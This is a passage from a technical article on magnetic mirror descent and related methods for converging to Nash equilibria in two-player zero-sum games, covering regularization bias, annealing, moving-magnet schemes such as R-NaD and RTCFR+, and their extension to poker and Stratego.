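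The number of actions matters much less. From a uniform starting policy, the KL divergence to any policy over n actions is at most ln n, so two players with 50 actions each start at a total divergence of at most 2 ln 50, about 7.8. Reducing this to 0.001 takes at most about 900 steps at α = 0.1 and about 90,000 at α = 0.01.

The short steps are needed to control the error E, so a method that avoids this error can take longer ones. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) starts from an idealized update in which each player responds to the opponent's next policy instead of the current one. With η as the step size of mirror descent on the regularized game, this update converges to the regularized equilibrium at a rate of 1 − ηα per step for any η up to 1/α, and reaches it in a single step when η = 1/α.

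Players cannot carry out this update directly, because each one's next policy depends on the other's. Cen and colleagues approximate it by having both players take a trial step to predict their next policies, compute their scores at those trial policies, and then redo the step from their original policies with the new scores. Steps can be as large as 1/(α+2L), a limit that hardly changes at low temperatures. With L = 1 and α = 0.01, halving the divergence takes at most 139 steps, or 278 evaluations of the scores, compared with 6,900 for magnetic mirror descent. Their optimistic variant needs only one new evaluation per step, but its steps must be shorter, so the total number of evaluations is nearly the same.

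The difference carries over to the original game. Bringing the duality gap below ε requires a temperature roughly proportional to ε. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, this takes about 1/ε² steps with regularization alone and 1/ε steps with both regularization and optimism, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither result requires a unique Nash equilibrium, whereas the linear rate for optimistic multiplicative weights without regularization does.

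These are worst-case guarantees, and the ranking can reverse in practice. On the four Diplomacy games, Sokota and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent converged faster than both methods from Cen and colleagues when each used the largest step its theory allowed. Four games are too few to settle which method is generally faster. Magnetic mirror descent is the simplest of the three to implement.

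### Quantal response equilibrium

In a one-shot game with a uniform magnet, the regularized equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this idea in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes. Each player sees every action's score with a random error and picks the action that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale α, the player chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(q(i)/α).

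Mistakes that lose more payoff are therefore rarer. A high temperature makes play nearly random, and a low one makes it close to a best reply. In equilibrium, each player's policy is the noisy response to the other's. For any positive α, exactly one pair of policies satisfies this condition, even in games with many Nash equilibria.

A non-uniform magnet adds a handicap to each action. The regularized equilibrium can be written as

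π(i) ∝ exp( [q(i) − α ln(1/ρ(i))] / α ),

so the player behaves as if action i scored α ln(1/ρ(i)) less than it really does. With α = ½, an action that the magnet plays 10% of the time has a handicap of 1.15, and one that it plays 60% of the time has a handicap of 0.26. The difference of 0.90 is almost as large as the whole range of payoffs in the three-action game.

Quantal response equilibrium has two versions in games with many moves. The ordinary version applies the noise to complete plans of play, while an agent quantal response equilibrium applies it separately at each decision point. The two generally differ.

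Theorem 3.4 covers the ordinary version if players describe their policies in sequence form and the penalty uses dilated entropy. Sequence form lists, for each sequence of a player's own actions, the probability that the player makes every choice in it. Dilated entropy weights each decision point by the probability that the player's own choices lead there. Reinforcement learning methods usually apply the rule at each decision point instead. With a uniform magnet, any pair of policies that this version of the rule leaves unchanged is an agent quantal response equilibrium, but Sokota and colleagues did not prove that this version converges. It did converge in their tests on four small games, although the distance to the equilibrium did not fall at every step.

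### The size of the bias

The form of the regularized equilibrium also determines how much a player could gain by leaving it. Let π̂ be one player's policy in the regularized equilibrium, and let q be the scores against the opponent's policy. Taking logarithms gives

q(i) = α ln( π̂(i)/ρ(i) ) + constant.

Average this equation first with the probabilities of any other policy p and then with those of π̂. Subtracting the two averages gives

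Σ p(i) q(i) − Σ π̂(i) q(i) = α[ KL(p, ρ) − KL(p, π̂) − KL(π̂, ρ) ].

The left side is what the player gains in the original game by switching from π̂ to p. Since KL divergence is never negative, the gain is at most α KL(p, ρ). If p always plays a single action y, then KL(p, ρ) = ln(1/ρ(y)), and so

gain from switching to y ≤ α ln(1/ρ(y)).

A player always has a best reply that is a single action, so the magnet's smallest action probability limits how much a player can gain by switching strategies. With a uniform magnet over n actions, no player can gain more than α ln n. Adding the two players' bounds gives a bound on the duality gap.

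The logarithm limits the harm from having many actions, but a magnet that makes good actions rare can still do a lot of harm. Suppose one action always scores 0.1 more than every other action, whatever the opponent does. If the magnet gives that action a probability of 0.001, the final policy plays it more than half the time only if exp(0.1/α) is greater than 999, which requires a temperature α below 0.0145. With a uniform magnet over ten actions, any temperature below 0.0455 is enough. For L = 1, the guaranteed time to halve the divergence at these temperatures is about 3,300 steps for the first magnet and 335 for the second.

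A magnet that gives an action zero probability is even worse, because the action's final probability is then zero at every positive temperature α. Lowering α cannot remove the bias if every Nash equilibrium gives that action positive probability.

The bias disappears if the magnet is already a Nash equilibrium. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that an interior magnet is the regularized equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The penalty has zero gradient at the magnet, so the only remaining condition is that neither player can gain by deviating in the original game.

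For one-shot games with KL divergence and a magnet that uses every action, the regularized equilibrium is unbiased only when the magnet is already a Nash equilibrium. The regularized equilibrium also uses every action, so if it were a Nash equilibrium, all of a player's actions would have the same expected payoff q(i), and the formula π̂(i) ∝ ρ(i) exp(q(i)/α) would reduce to π̂ = ρ. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability stays bounded away from zero with a fixed uniform magnet. The exceptions are games such as rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium is uniform.

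### A biased magnet in the three-action game

The bias becomes visible if both players instead use the magnet (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with α = ½. The regularized equilibrium must satisfy π(i) ∝ ρ(i) exp(2q(i)), and solving this numerically gives (0.644, 0.193, 0.163). Against this policy, a, b and c score 0.515, 0.260 and 0.725. Multiplying each magnet probability by exp(2q(i)) gives 1.680, 0.505 and 0.426, which normalize to the same policy.

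The next table shows magnetic mirror descent moving toward this point with η = 2, starting from uniform play, which is the Nash equilibrium of the original game.

| Step | Policy (a, b, c) | KL(π̂, π) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.2014 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.473, 0.334, 0.193 | 0.0653 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.574, 0.277, 0.150 | 0.0187 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.625, 0.233, 0.142 | 0.0054 | 0.196 |
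| 4 | 0.645, 0.209, 0.146 | 0.0016 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.650, 0.198, 0.152 | 0.0005 | 0.226 |
| Limit | 0.644, 0.193, 0.163 | 0 | 0.225 |

The theorem guarantees that the divergence at least halves at each step, and here it falls by about 70%. The algorithm converges quickly while moving away from an unexploitable policy.

The final policy, the regularized equilibrium, is also more exploitable than the magnet. The best reply to the magnet is c, which wins 65% of the time against it and 72.5% against the regularized equilibrium. Yet the regularized equilibrium is closer to uniform play in KL divergence, with KL(u, π̂) = 0.200 compared with 0.241 for the magnet.

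The two measures depend on different features of the policy. KL(u, π) depends on the average of the log probabilities, so a relative increase in a rare action's probability has a large effect. Moving from the magnet to the regularized equilibrium raises ln π(c) by 0.490 and ln π(a) by 0.070, and lowers ln π(b) by 0.440. The average therefore rises by 0.040, and the divergence falls by the same amount.

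Exploitability is the best reply's score above one half. The best reply here is c, which beats a and loses to b, so exploitability is half the difference between π(a) and π(b). This difference grows from 0.300 to 0.450, which raises exploitability from 0.150 to 0.225. The increase in π(c) doesn't protect the player, since c only ties with itself.

The drop in KL divergence is no coincidence. Both π̂ and uniform play earn one half against π̂, so switching from one to the other gains nothing, and the identity for the gain becomes

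KL(u, ρ) = KL(u, π̂) + KL(π̂, ρ).

In numbers, 0.2405 = 0.2004 + 0.0401. In this game, the regularized equilibrium is always closer to uniform play in KL divergence than the magnet, unless the magnet is already uniform. It is not guaranteed to be less exploitable than the magnet, as solving the game at other temperatures with the same magnet shows. The last column gives the number of steps guaranteed to halve the divergence from the regularized equilibrium at the largest allowed step size.

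| α | Regularized equilibrium | KL(u, π̂) | Exploitability | Bound α ln 10 | Steps to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.642, 0.234, 0.124 | 0.229 | 0.204 | 2.303 | under 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.644, 0.193, 0.163 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 1.151 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.538, 0.181, 0.281 | 0.101 | 0.178 | 0.461 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.432, 0.230, 0.338 | 0.032 | 0.101 | 0.230 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.341, 0.321, 0.338 | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 1,730 |

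At a very high temperature the policy stays at the magnet, whose exploitability is 0.150. Lowering the temperature first makes the policy more exploitable and then less so. Of the temperatures listed, only 0.1 and 0.01 give a policy less exploitable than the magnet. The bound is not useful at temperatures of 0.5 and above, because exploitability in this game cannot exceed 0.5. At low temperatures, the bound is within a factor of about 2.4 of the true exploitability.

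### Lowering the temperature over time

The bias bound is proportional to α, so one way to approach a Nash equilibrium is to lower the temperature during learning (annealing). This weakens the magnet's pull without changing the magnet itself.

In the version that is simplest to analyze, each stage holds α fixed until the players are close to the regularized equilibrium. They then halve α and start the next stage with a smaller step size. Theorem 3.4 applies within each stage. Since the number of steps needed for a given reduction in divergence grows as 1/α², each stage takes about four times as many steps as the one before, ignoring logarithmic factors. All the earlier stages together take about a third as many steps as the last one, because 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Annealing in stages therefore takes only slightly longer than using the final temperature throughout. Cen and colleagues suggest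 a similar schedule for their own methods but omit the details, calling the extension straightforward.

Practical schedules usually lower the temperature at every step, so the regularized equilibrium moves while the policies are approaching it. The theorem still limits how fast the temperature can fall. Over T steps, the guaranteed contraction is the product of 1/(1+ηₜαₜ), which tends to zero only if the sum of ηₜαₜ grows without limit. Since ηₜ can be at most αₜ/L², the sum of αₜ² must also grow without limit.

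When L = 1 and ηₜ = αₜ, letting both fall as 1/√t gives a guaranteed contraction factor of 1/(T+1) after T steps, which tends to zero. If both fall as 1/t, the factor never drops below about 0.27, so the guarantee does not rule out the policy stalling far from the equilibrium, however long learning continues. Under this guarantee, temperatures that follow a power of t can therefore fall no faster than 1/√t, which is consistent with the 1/ε² steps needed for an accuracy of ε.

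Meeting this requirement is not enough to prove convergence. Each step contracts toward that step's regularized equilibrium, so a proof must also bound how far the equilibrium moves between steps. *NashDreamer* states that its authors know of no convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with annealed regularization.

Some schedules used in experiments also exceed the theorem's step limit. For the Diplomacy games, Sokota and colleagues kept η at 1/10 and set αₜ to 1/(5√t), with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Even with the payoffs centered so that L is at most ½, the general limit η ≤ 4αₜ holds only for the first 64 steps. The theorem does not explain the convergence observed in such runs or in their tests on poker and other games.

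*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) does prove that a related learner's current policy converges to a Nash equilibrium. The learner lowers the weight of an entropy bonus as t^(−1/8) and the step size as t^(−5/8). The step size shrinks much faster than the weight, partly because players see only the payoff of the action they took and have to estimate the other scores. Convergence is slow. Even the faster of the paper's two rates for one-shot games is about t^(−1/6), and it bounds only the expected error. At that rate, halving the error takes roughly 64 times as many rounds.

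Players can also remove the bias at a constant temperature by replacing the magnet as they learn, and the step size then does not have to shrink.

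## Moving the magnet to reach the unregularized equilibrium

The players remove the bias while keeping the temperature constant by running two nested loops. The inner loop applies magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet until their policies are close to the regularized equilibrium. The outer loop makes that equilibrium the new magnet and restarts the inner loop from there.

*NashPG* shows that a magnet giving every action positive probability stops moving exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. We still need to show that the magnets approach such a point.

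Wang and colleagues note that the inner loop can replace magnetic mirror descent with any method whose current policy converges to the regularized equilibrium, such as Nash-MD. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that Nash-MD's divergence from this equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/T over T steps. On its own, with a fixed reference policy, Nash-MD converges only to the regularized equilibrium.

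### The outer loop as a proximal-point method

Let ρₖ be the magnet in stage k and ρₖ₊₁ the regularized equilibrium it leads to. The equilibrium condition is

ρₖ₊₁(i) ∝ ρₖ(i) exp( qₖ₊₁(i)/α ),

where qₖ₊₁ holds the scores against the opponent's policy in ρₖ₊₁. This is the mirror descent formula with step size 1/α, except that the scores come from the new policies instead of the old ones. In optimization, an update of this kind is a step of the proximal-point method. It has no closed form, because the new policies appear on both sides, so the inner loop has to find them by iteration.

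Using the new scores makes play spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. Close to uniform play in the three-action game, a mirror descent step of size 1/α multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by 1 + 1/(12α²), while a proximal step divides it by the same number. At α = ½, the factors are 4/3 and 3/4.

### Why each new magnet is closer to equilibrium

The proof uses the three-point identity, which holds for any policies p, π and ρ if π and ρ use every action:

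KL(p, ρ) = KL(p, π) + KL(π, ρ) + Σ ( p(i) − π(i) ) ln( π(i)/ρ(i) ).

Writing out the logarithms on both sides confirms it. Now let p be a Nash equilibrium policy π*, let π be the new magnet ρₖ₊₁, and let ρ be the old magnet ρₖ. The equilibrium condition says that ln( ρₖ₊₁(i)/ρₖ(i) ) equals qₖ₊₁(i)/α plus a constant. The constant cancels because both policies' probabilities sum to one, which leaves

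KL(π*, ρₖ₊₁) = KL(π*, ρₖ) − KL(ρₖ₊₁, ρₖ) − (1/α) Σ ( π*(i) − ρₖ₊₁(i) ) qₖ₊₁(i).

The last sum is the player's gain from switching to π* while the opponent stays at the new magnet. One player's gain can be negative, but the two players' gains add up to at least zero. The first player's payoff is at least the value of the game, v, if the first player switches to an equilibrium policy, and at most v if the second player switches instead. The sum of the two gains is the difference between these payoffs, so it is at least v − v = 0.

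Adding the identities for both players, with KL now standing for the sum of their divergences, gives

KL(π*, ρₖ₊₁) ≤ KL(π*, ρₖ) − KL(ρₖ₊₁, ρₖ).

When both players share one magnet in a symmetric game, their gains are equal and the inequality holds for each player separately. The inequality holds at every positive temperature, and only the inner loop has a step-size limit.

Summing the inequality over all stages shows that the moves KL(ρₖ₊₁, ρₖ) add up to at most KL(π*, ρ₀), so they shrink to zero. If some equilibrium π* uses every action, the bound on KL(π*, ρₖ) also keeps every probability in the magnet above a fixed positive level, so the magnets have a limit point that uses every action. Because the moves shrink to zero, this limit point is its own regularized equilibrium, and therefore a Nash equilibrium. The inequality applies to this equilibrium too, so the divergence from it never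 increases, and the whole sequence converges to it.

The argument gives no convergence rate because it does not establish how quickly the moves shrink. It also assumes that the inner loop finds each regularized equilibrium exactly.

### The later stages of the three-action game

The first stage, with magnet (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and α = ½, ended at (0.644, 0.193, 0.163). With this policy as the new magnet, the regularized equilibrium is (0.591, 0.144, 0.264). The scores of a, b and c against this equilibrium are 0.440, 0.337 and 0.723. Multiplying each magnet probability by exp(2q(i)) gives 1.551, 0.379 and 0.694, and dividing these by their sum gives the same equilibrium policy. The next table continues the process, with each stage solved exactly.

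| Stages completed | Magnet (a, b, c) | KL(u, ρ) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.2405 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.644, 0.193, 0.163 | 0.2004 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.591, 0.144, 0.264 | 0.1651 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.478, 0.137, 0.386 | 0.1289 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.356, 0.160, 0.484 | 0.0985 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.266, 0.211, 0.523 | 0.0772 | 0.128 |
| 6 | 0.219, 0.284, 0.498 | 0.0608 | 0.140 |

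The second stage lowers the KL divergence from 0.200 to 0.165, but a best reply's win rate barely changes, from 72.5% to 72.3%. Exploitability first drops below its starting value after the fourth stage, then rises again. The magnet is spiraling inward, and the best reply changes from c to b as it moves. The proof guarantees only that the divergence falls, so someone watching exploitability alone might conclude after the sixth stage that the method had stopped working.

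Near uniform play, each stage reduces the divergence by a quarter and rotates the policy 30 degrees around the equilibrium. At this rate, exploitability stays below 0.01 after about 25 stages, or about 250 updates at ten per stage. A fixed magnet needs a temperature of about 0.01 to reach the same exploitability, and at that temperature the convergence theorem guarantees only that the divergence halves every 1,730 updates.

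With a moving magnet, the temperature affects how fast the players learn but not where they end up. Lowering the temperature moves the magnet further each time but requires a longer inner loop. Suppose each inner loop uses the largest allowed step and runs until the theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in its divergence. Close to uniform play, halving the divergence from the Nash equilibrium then takes about 43 updates at α = 1, 24 at α = ½ and 55 at α = 0.1. The number of updates therefore varies by little more than a factor of two over a tenfold range of temperatures.

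### Choosing when to move the magnet

In practice, the players have to stop each inner loop before it fully converges. If they move the magnet too early, it stays so close to the current policy that its pull almost disappears, but if they move it too late, they use most of their updates to approach a biased target they are about to replace.

**Copying after a fixed number of updates.** This is the simplest schedule, and Magnetic Preference Optimization uses it. In the three-action game, a short calculation shows how many updates are enough. Small deviations from uniform play lie in a plane, so a complex number can represent each one. With α = ½ and η = 2, a policy at deviation z and a magnet at deviation w lead, to a close approximation, to a new policy at

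z′ = ( ½ + i/(2√3) ) z + ½w.

The first term includes the rotation that makes mirror descent spiral, and the second is the magnet's pull. The table shows what happens when the players copy the current policy into the magnet after every N updates.

| Updates per magnet (N) | Factor on KL divergence per magnet | Updates to halve the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.083 | never |
| 2 | 1.028 | never |
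| 3 | 0.926 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.747 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 241 |

With one or two updates per magnet, the policy spirals outward, even though the step size satisfies the limit in the convergence theorem. Three updates are enough to turn the spiral inward, and five give the fastest progress. Past ten, more updates don't improve the next magnet, and total computation grows in proportion to N. Moving the magnet too late therefore only wastes computation, while moving it too early can prevent convergence. These numbers apply to one small game at one temperature. A lower temperature weakens the pull toward the magnet and requires more updates between moves.

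**Copying on convergence.** The players can instead wait until the inner loop has converged before copying the policy into the magnet, which comes closest to the assumptions of the proof. But Wang and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell when the loop has converged. In a small game, the players can compute the duality gap of the regularized game. In a large game, computing the gap requires finding best replies, which may take a separate training run. Checking whether the policy has stopped changing takes less computation but is less reliable, because small steps also produce small changes and a policy trained on noisy scores never settles completely.

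A fixed threshold also makes the process stall at a distance from the Nash equilibrium that depends on the threshold. As the magnets approach the equilibrium, the distance between one magnet and the next shrinks until a new stage passes the test almost at once. The players then move the magnet after every update or two, which drives the policy outward again in the three-action game. The threshold therefore has to tighten over time. With exact scores, this takes few extra updates because the inner loop converges linearly. For example, the number of updates needed to reduce the error in stage k to 1/k² grows only as ln k.

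The magnet can also be a trailing average, updated at every step with weight κ on the newest policy and 1 − κ on the old magnet. Near uniform play in the three-action game, with α and η as before, the policy spirals outward if κ is above about 0.55. At κ = 0.2 the divergence halves about every 13 updates, slightly faster than with the best fixed interval, while at κ = 0.01 it takes about 140. The magnet never jumps under this schedule, but κ has to balance the same two risks as N. With neural networks, averaging the weights only approximates averaging the policies, and the approximation is better when the networks are similar.

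None of the convergence theorems discussed below covers a trailing average. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses a slowly moving reference policy, but only inside a proof. The reference takes one exact gradient step whenever play visits its state, so the step size directly limits how fast it moves. The paper avoids using the exact regularized equilibria as the reference because it would then have to bound how sensitive they are to changes in the game. The reference serves only to analyze the players' policies, and the algorithm does not pull the policies toward it.

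### Perolat and the first convergence proof

The idea of replacing the magnet is older than magnetic mirror descent. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) extended the results on cycling to games with many moves and hidden information. They then built the magnet's penalty into the rewards, which they call a reward transformation. The opponent gains whatever the player loses to the penalty, so the game remains zero-sum.

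The analysis of the inner loop assumes continuous time, with infinitely small steps. With one version of the penalty, the distance from the regularized equilibrium after time t is at most e^(−αt) times its starting value. This version divides the penalty at each decision point by the probability that the opponent's choices and chance lead there, which is awkward when players learn from sampled games. The version for two-player zero-sum games leaves out the division, but its guaranteed rate is only α times a lower bound on that probability. Some decision points in a long game are very unlikely to be reached, so the guaranteed convergence can be extremely slow.

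For the outer loop, Perolat and colleagues proved the inequality above and a version for games of many moves, which weights each player's divergence at a decision point by how often the equilibrium policy leads there. They concluded that the magnets converge if every Nash equilibrium uses all actions, and conjectured that this condition is unnecessary. The result guarantees that the magnets reach the equilibrium in the limit but gives no rate of convergence.

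Experiments with neural networks compared a moving magnet with annealing, which lowers the temperature during training. In Leduc poker, a small variant with 936 decision points, annealing from a temperature of 1 to 0.05 reduced the duality gap to 0.10. The best earlier result for neural fictitious self-play, a method that trains a second network to imitate the average policy, was 0.12. However, training could diverge when the final temperature was very low.

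With a moving magnet and a constant temperature, training converged even at very high temperatures, which Perolat and colleagues saw as a considerable advantage. Similarly, in the three-action game, the amount of computation needed changes little with temperature. Perolat and colleagues replaced the magnet every 75,000 steps and blended the old penalty into the new one over the first half of each interval. Because the penalties are logarithmic, blending them is equivalent to using a geometric mixture of the two magnets, so the inner loop's target moves smoothly instead of jumping. The algorithm later became known as R-NaD, and DeepNash used it to play Stratego.

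### Abe and the first rates

In *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) proved a convergence rate for the moving-magnet method. They call the magnet a slingshot strategy and replace it with the current policy at fixed intervals. They keep the temperature constant because it is hard to choose a good step size while the penalty keeps shrinking.

The convergence rates apply when the penalties for moving away from the magnet and from the current policy are both squared Euclidean distances. If the players receive exact scores for T updates and replace the magnet about every ln T updates, the duality gap of the current policy is at most on the order of ln T/√T. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes four times as many updates.

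The main steps can be reconstructed from the proximal-point argument. With squared distances, the moves satisfy

Σ ½‖ρₖ₊₁ − ρₖ‖² ≤ ½‖π* − ρ₀‖²,

so the shortest of K moves is at most ‖π* − ρ₀‖/√K. An exact proximal step with Euclidean distance never increases the distance between two starting points, so no move is longer than the one before it, and the bound also applies to the last move. A player's gain from leaving the new magnet is at most α times the length of this move times the largest distance between two policies. The duality gap therefore falls as 1/√K. Because the inner loop converges linearly, about ln T updates per stage make its error small enough to preserve this rate.

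The last part of the argument fails for KL divergence. In the inner loop's solution, a player's gain from switching to a single action y is

α[ ln( ρₖ₊₁(y)/ρₖ(y) ) − KL(ρₖ₊₁, ρₖ) ].

Suppose there are two actions and the probability of the rare one doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The magnet has moved by only 0.00004 in KL divergence, but at α = ½ the player could still gain 0.35 by switching to the rare action. A small move therefore implies low exploitability only if rare probabilities are kept from being too small.

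For KL divergence, Abe and colleagues prove only asymptotic convergence, assuming that the players solve every regularized game exactly. Their theorem does not require Perolat's condition that the equilibria use every action. It also covers several other penalties, including forward KL if the first magnet uses every action.

With noisy scores, the inner loop's squared error falls only at a rate of about 1/N over N updates, and the step size must shrink within each stage and reset with each new magnet. The stages must therefore be much longer. Abe and colleagues let their length grow as T^(4/5), which allows only about T^(1/5) magnets in T updates. With constants set to one, a million updates allow about 16 magnets with 63,000 updates each. The expected duality gap is then on the order of ln T/T^(1/10), so halving it takes roughly a thousand times as many updates. This is still a stronger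 kind of result than those they cite for earlier methods that lower the temperature under noise, which were only asymptotic.

Proposition D.7 shows that the updates of Abe and colleagues and Sokota and colleagues are identical after a change of step size if the penalty and the term that keeps each update close to the current strategy use the same distance. Abe and colleagues describe the two updates as very similar but essentially different, because theirs adds the penalty to the gradient instead of the payoff. Abe's theorem allows only step sizes below 1/α, so each one corresponds to a step size in magnetic mirror descent. The rates therefore carry over to the Euclidean form of magnetic mirror descent with a moving magnet, but not to the KL form that most applications use.

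In experiments on three-player versions of rock-paper-scissors and on games with random payoffs, the moving magnet beat both multiplicative weights and its optimistic version, with and without noise. With exact scores, the version with squared distances converged fastest. Each three-player game consisted of zero-sum games between pairs of players, and the largest had 50 actions per player, so these results are only weak evidence of how the method would perform with neural networks.

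### Meng and regret-based inner loops

Choosing a step size is harder when the inner loop must solve a new game after every change of magnet. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games*, avoid this problem by using CFR+ for the inner loop. They prove that its current policy converges to the regularized equilibrium for any step size and any starting value of the accumulated regrets. The proof bounds the sum, over all steps, of the squared distance to the equilibrium, so the distance must go to zero, but it gives no convergence rate for the current policy.

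In games with many moves, the theorem also requires a minimum probability for every action. Without one, a tiny change in play could greatly alter the scores at decision points that the players almost never reach. The complete algorithm, RTCFR+, halves this minimum each time it replaces the magnet. Meng and colleagues rely on other papers for the convergence of the outer loop.

RTCFR+ keeps its accumulated regrets when it replaces the magnet and begins a new stage. In the experiments, the algorithm never converged when these regrets were reset to zero at each new stage. Larger accumulated regrets make the policy change less from one step to the next, so resetting them allows larger changes.

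Meng and colleagues tested RTCFR+ for 20,000 iterations on nine versions of five games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. It converged faster than CFR+ in all nine. Compared with other methods whose current policy provably converges, it fell behind only in small games such as Kuhn poker, and it trailed one of these methods only early in the run. Meng and colleagues changed the magnet every 100 iterations in every game, although tuning the interval separately for each game improved some results. How to choose the interval automatically is an open problem.

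The comparison with R-NaD in these tests is less informative. Meng and colleagues ran it with a temperature of 0.00001, a step size of 0.1 and a new magnet every 1,000 iterations. With these values, the magnet's weight in magnetic mirror descent would grow to only about 0.1% before each replacement. If R-NaD behaves similarly, the magnet was replaced far too early to have much effect.

| Work | Distance | Conditions | Result for the original game |
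|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | KL | Exact inner solutions, all equilibria use every action | Converges, no rate |
| Abe and colleagues | KL | Exact inner solutions | Converges, no rate |
| Abe and colleagues | Squared Euclidean | Exact scores | ln T/√T |
| Abe and colleagues | Squared Euclidean | Noisy scores | ln T/T^(1/10), in expectation |
| Meng and colleagues | Squared Euclidean | Exact scores, shrinking minimum probabilities | Converges if the outer loop does, no rate |

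### Work from 2025

Later work has mostly improved the inner loop or changed the game it solves. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* adds an adaptive version of the reward transformation to CFR+ and to a variant that discounts old regrets. It reports the best results in every game tested except Liar's Dice. In these tests, R-NaD converged only in Kuhn poker, though this may again depend on its settings.

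*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) applies the moving magnet to extensive-form perfect equilibrium, a stricter goal that requires good play even at decision points that players reach only by mistake. It approximates this equilibrium by giving every action a minimum probability. The paper proves that each regularized solution is closer to the equilibrium of this modified game than the previous magnet was, though the convergence is again asymptotic.

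Penalizing only one player can make a moving magnet unnecessary. *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (2025) shows that when the penalty is weak enough, solving the penalized game gives an equilibrium strategy of the original game. This works because a player's worst-case payoff is piecewise linear in the player's policy, so a small enough penalty can determine which optimal policy is selected but cannot make the player prefer a suboptimal one. A variant keeps a linear convergence rate for the current policy without any tuning of the penalty.

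### Optimistic and extragradient updates

Optimistic and extragradient methods make the current policy converge without a magnet. Both approximate the proximal-point step by predicting the next scores, optimistic methods from the latest change and extragradient methods from a trial step. According to Abe and colleagues, the gradient versions of both methods reach a duality gap on the order of 1/√T, and an accelerated optimistic method reaches 1/T. For preference games, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly to the original equilibrium after an initial phase, at a rate that depends on the game. The theorem requires an equilibrium that uses every action, though it need not be the only equilibrium. This condition is demanding for language models, because an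 equilibrium can use every possible response only if even the worst response wins half the time against it. Abe and colleagues also cite experiments in which optimistic multiplicative weights kept circling the equilibrium when the scores were noisy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies the extragradient approach to preference games.

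## Results in poker, hidden-board games and Stratego

Most of the guarantees so far concern one-shot games. In games with many moves, the linear convergence rate holds for the sequence-form version of magnetic mirror descent, which requires a pass through every decision in the game. All the large experiments apply the rule separately at each decision. This method works with neural networks and sampled play but does not have this convergence guarantee.

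### Information states and the sequence form

An information state consists of everything a player has observed and done so far, which is all the player knows when choosing an action. In Kuhn poker, a small example, the deck has a jack, a queen and a king, and each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player can also bet. A player who faces a bet calls or folds. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so both deals belong to the same information state and the policy must assign the same action probabilities in both.

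Each player has six information states with two actions at each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 complete plans of play. The sequence form avoids listing them by recording one weight for each action a at each information state h:

x(h, a) = x(p(h)) · π(h, a).

Here p(h) is the player's own last choice on the way to h, and the weight at the start of the game is 1. If the first player checks a king 40% of the time and then calls a bet half the time, "check, then call" has weight 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Twelve of these weights describe a player's whole policy in Kuhn poker, and dividing each weight by the one before it gives the action probabilities.

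The expected payoff is linear in each player's weights, just as it is linear in the probabilities of a one-shot game. The game is therefore monotone, and its gradients change at a bounded rate, which is why the convergence theorem of Sokota and colleagues also covers the sequence form. The penalty in this case, the dilated entropy, is

Σ x(p(h)) Σ π(h, a) ln π(h, a),

where the outer sum runs over information states and the inner one over actions. Their result was the first linear rate to a quantal response equilibrium in such games for a method that uses only gradients.

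Each update still has a closed form. The player solves the last decision points first, adds the resulting value to the score of the action that leads there, and works back to the start of the game. The computation grows with the number of information states, so this version is infeasible for a game like Stratego, where the pieces alone have more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

### Applying the rule at each decision point

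The per-decision version applies the usual closed form at each information state, with action values as the scores. These are the expected payoffs of the actions once play has reached that state. A network can estimate them from sampled games, without a list of all the information states. But the convergence proof no longer applies, and Kuhn poker shows one reason. Suppose the first player bets a jack with probability x and a king with probability y. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet wins two chips by calling a jack, loses two by calling a king and loses one by folding. The action values are

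q(call) = 2(x − y)/(x + y),  q(fold) = −1.

If x = 0.01 and y = 0.03, calling scores −1, the same as folding. Swapping the two probabilities raises the score for calling to +1. Changing each probability by 0.02 therefore moves the score by 2, and swapping 0.0001 with 0.0003 would move it just as far. No finite L limits how quickly these scores can change, so the theorem's smoothness condition fails. The payoff also depends on products of the probabilities of a player's successive choices, so the cancellation that makes one-shot games monotone no longer holds in general.

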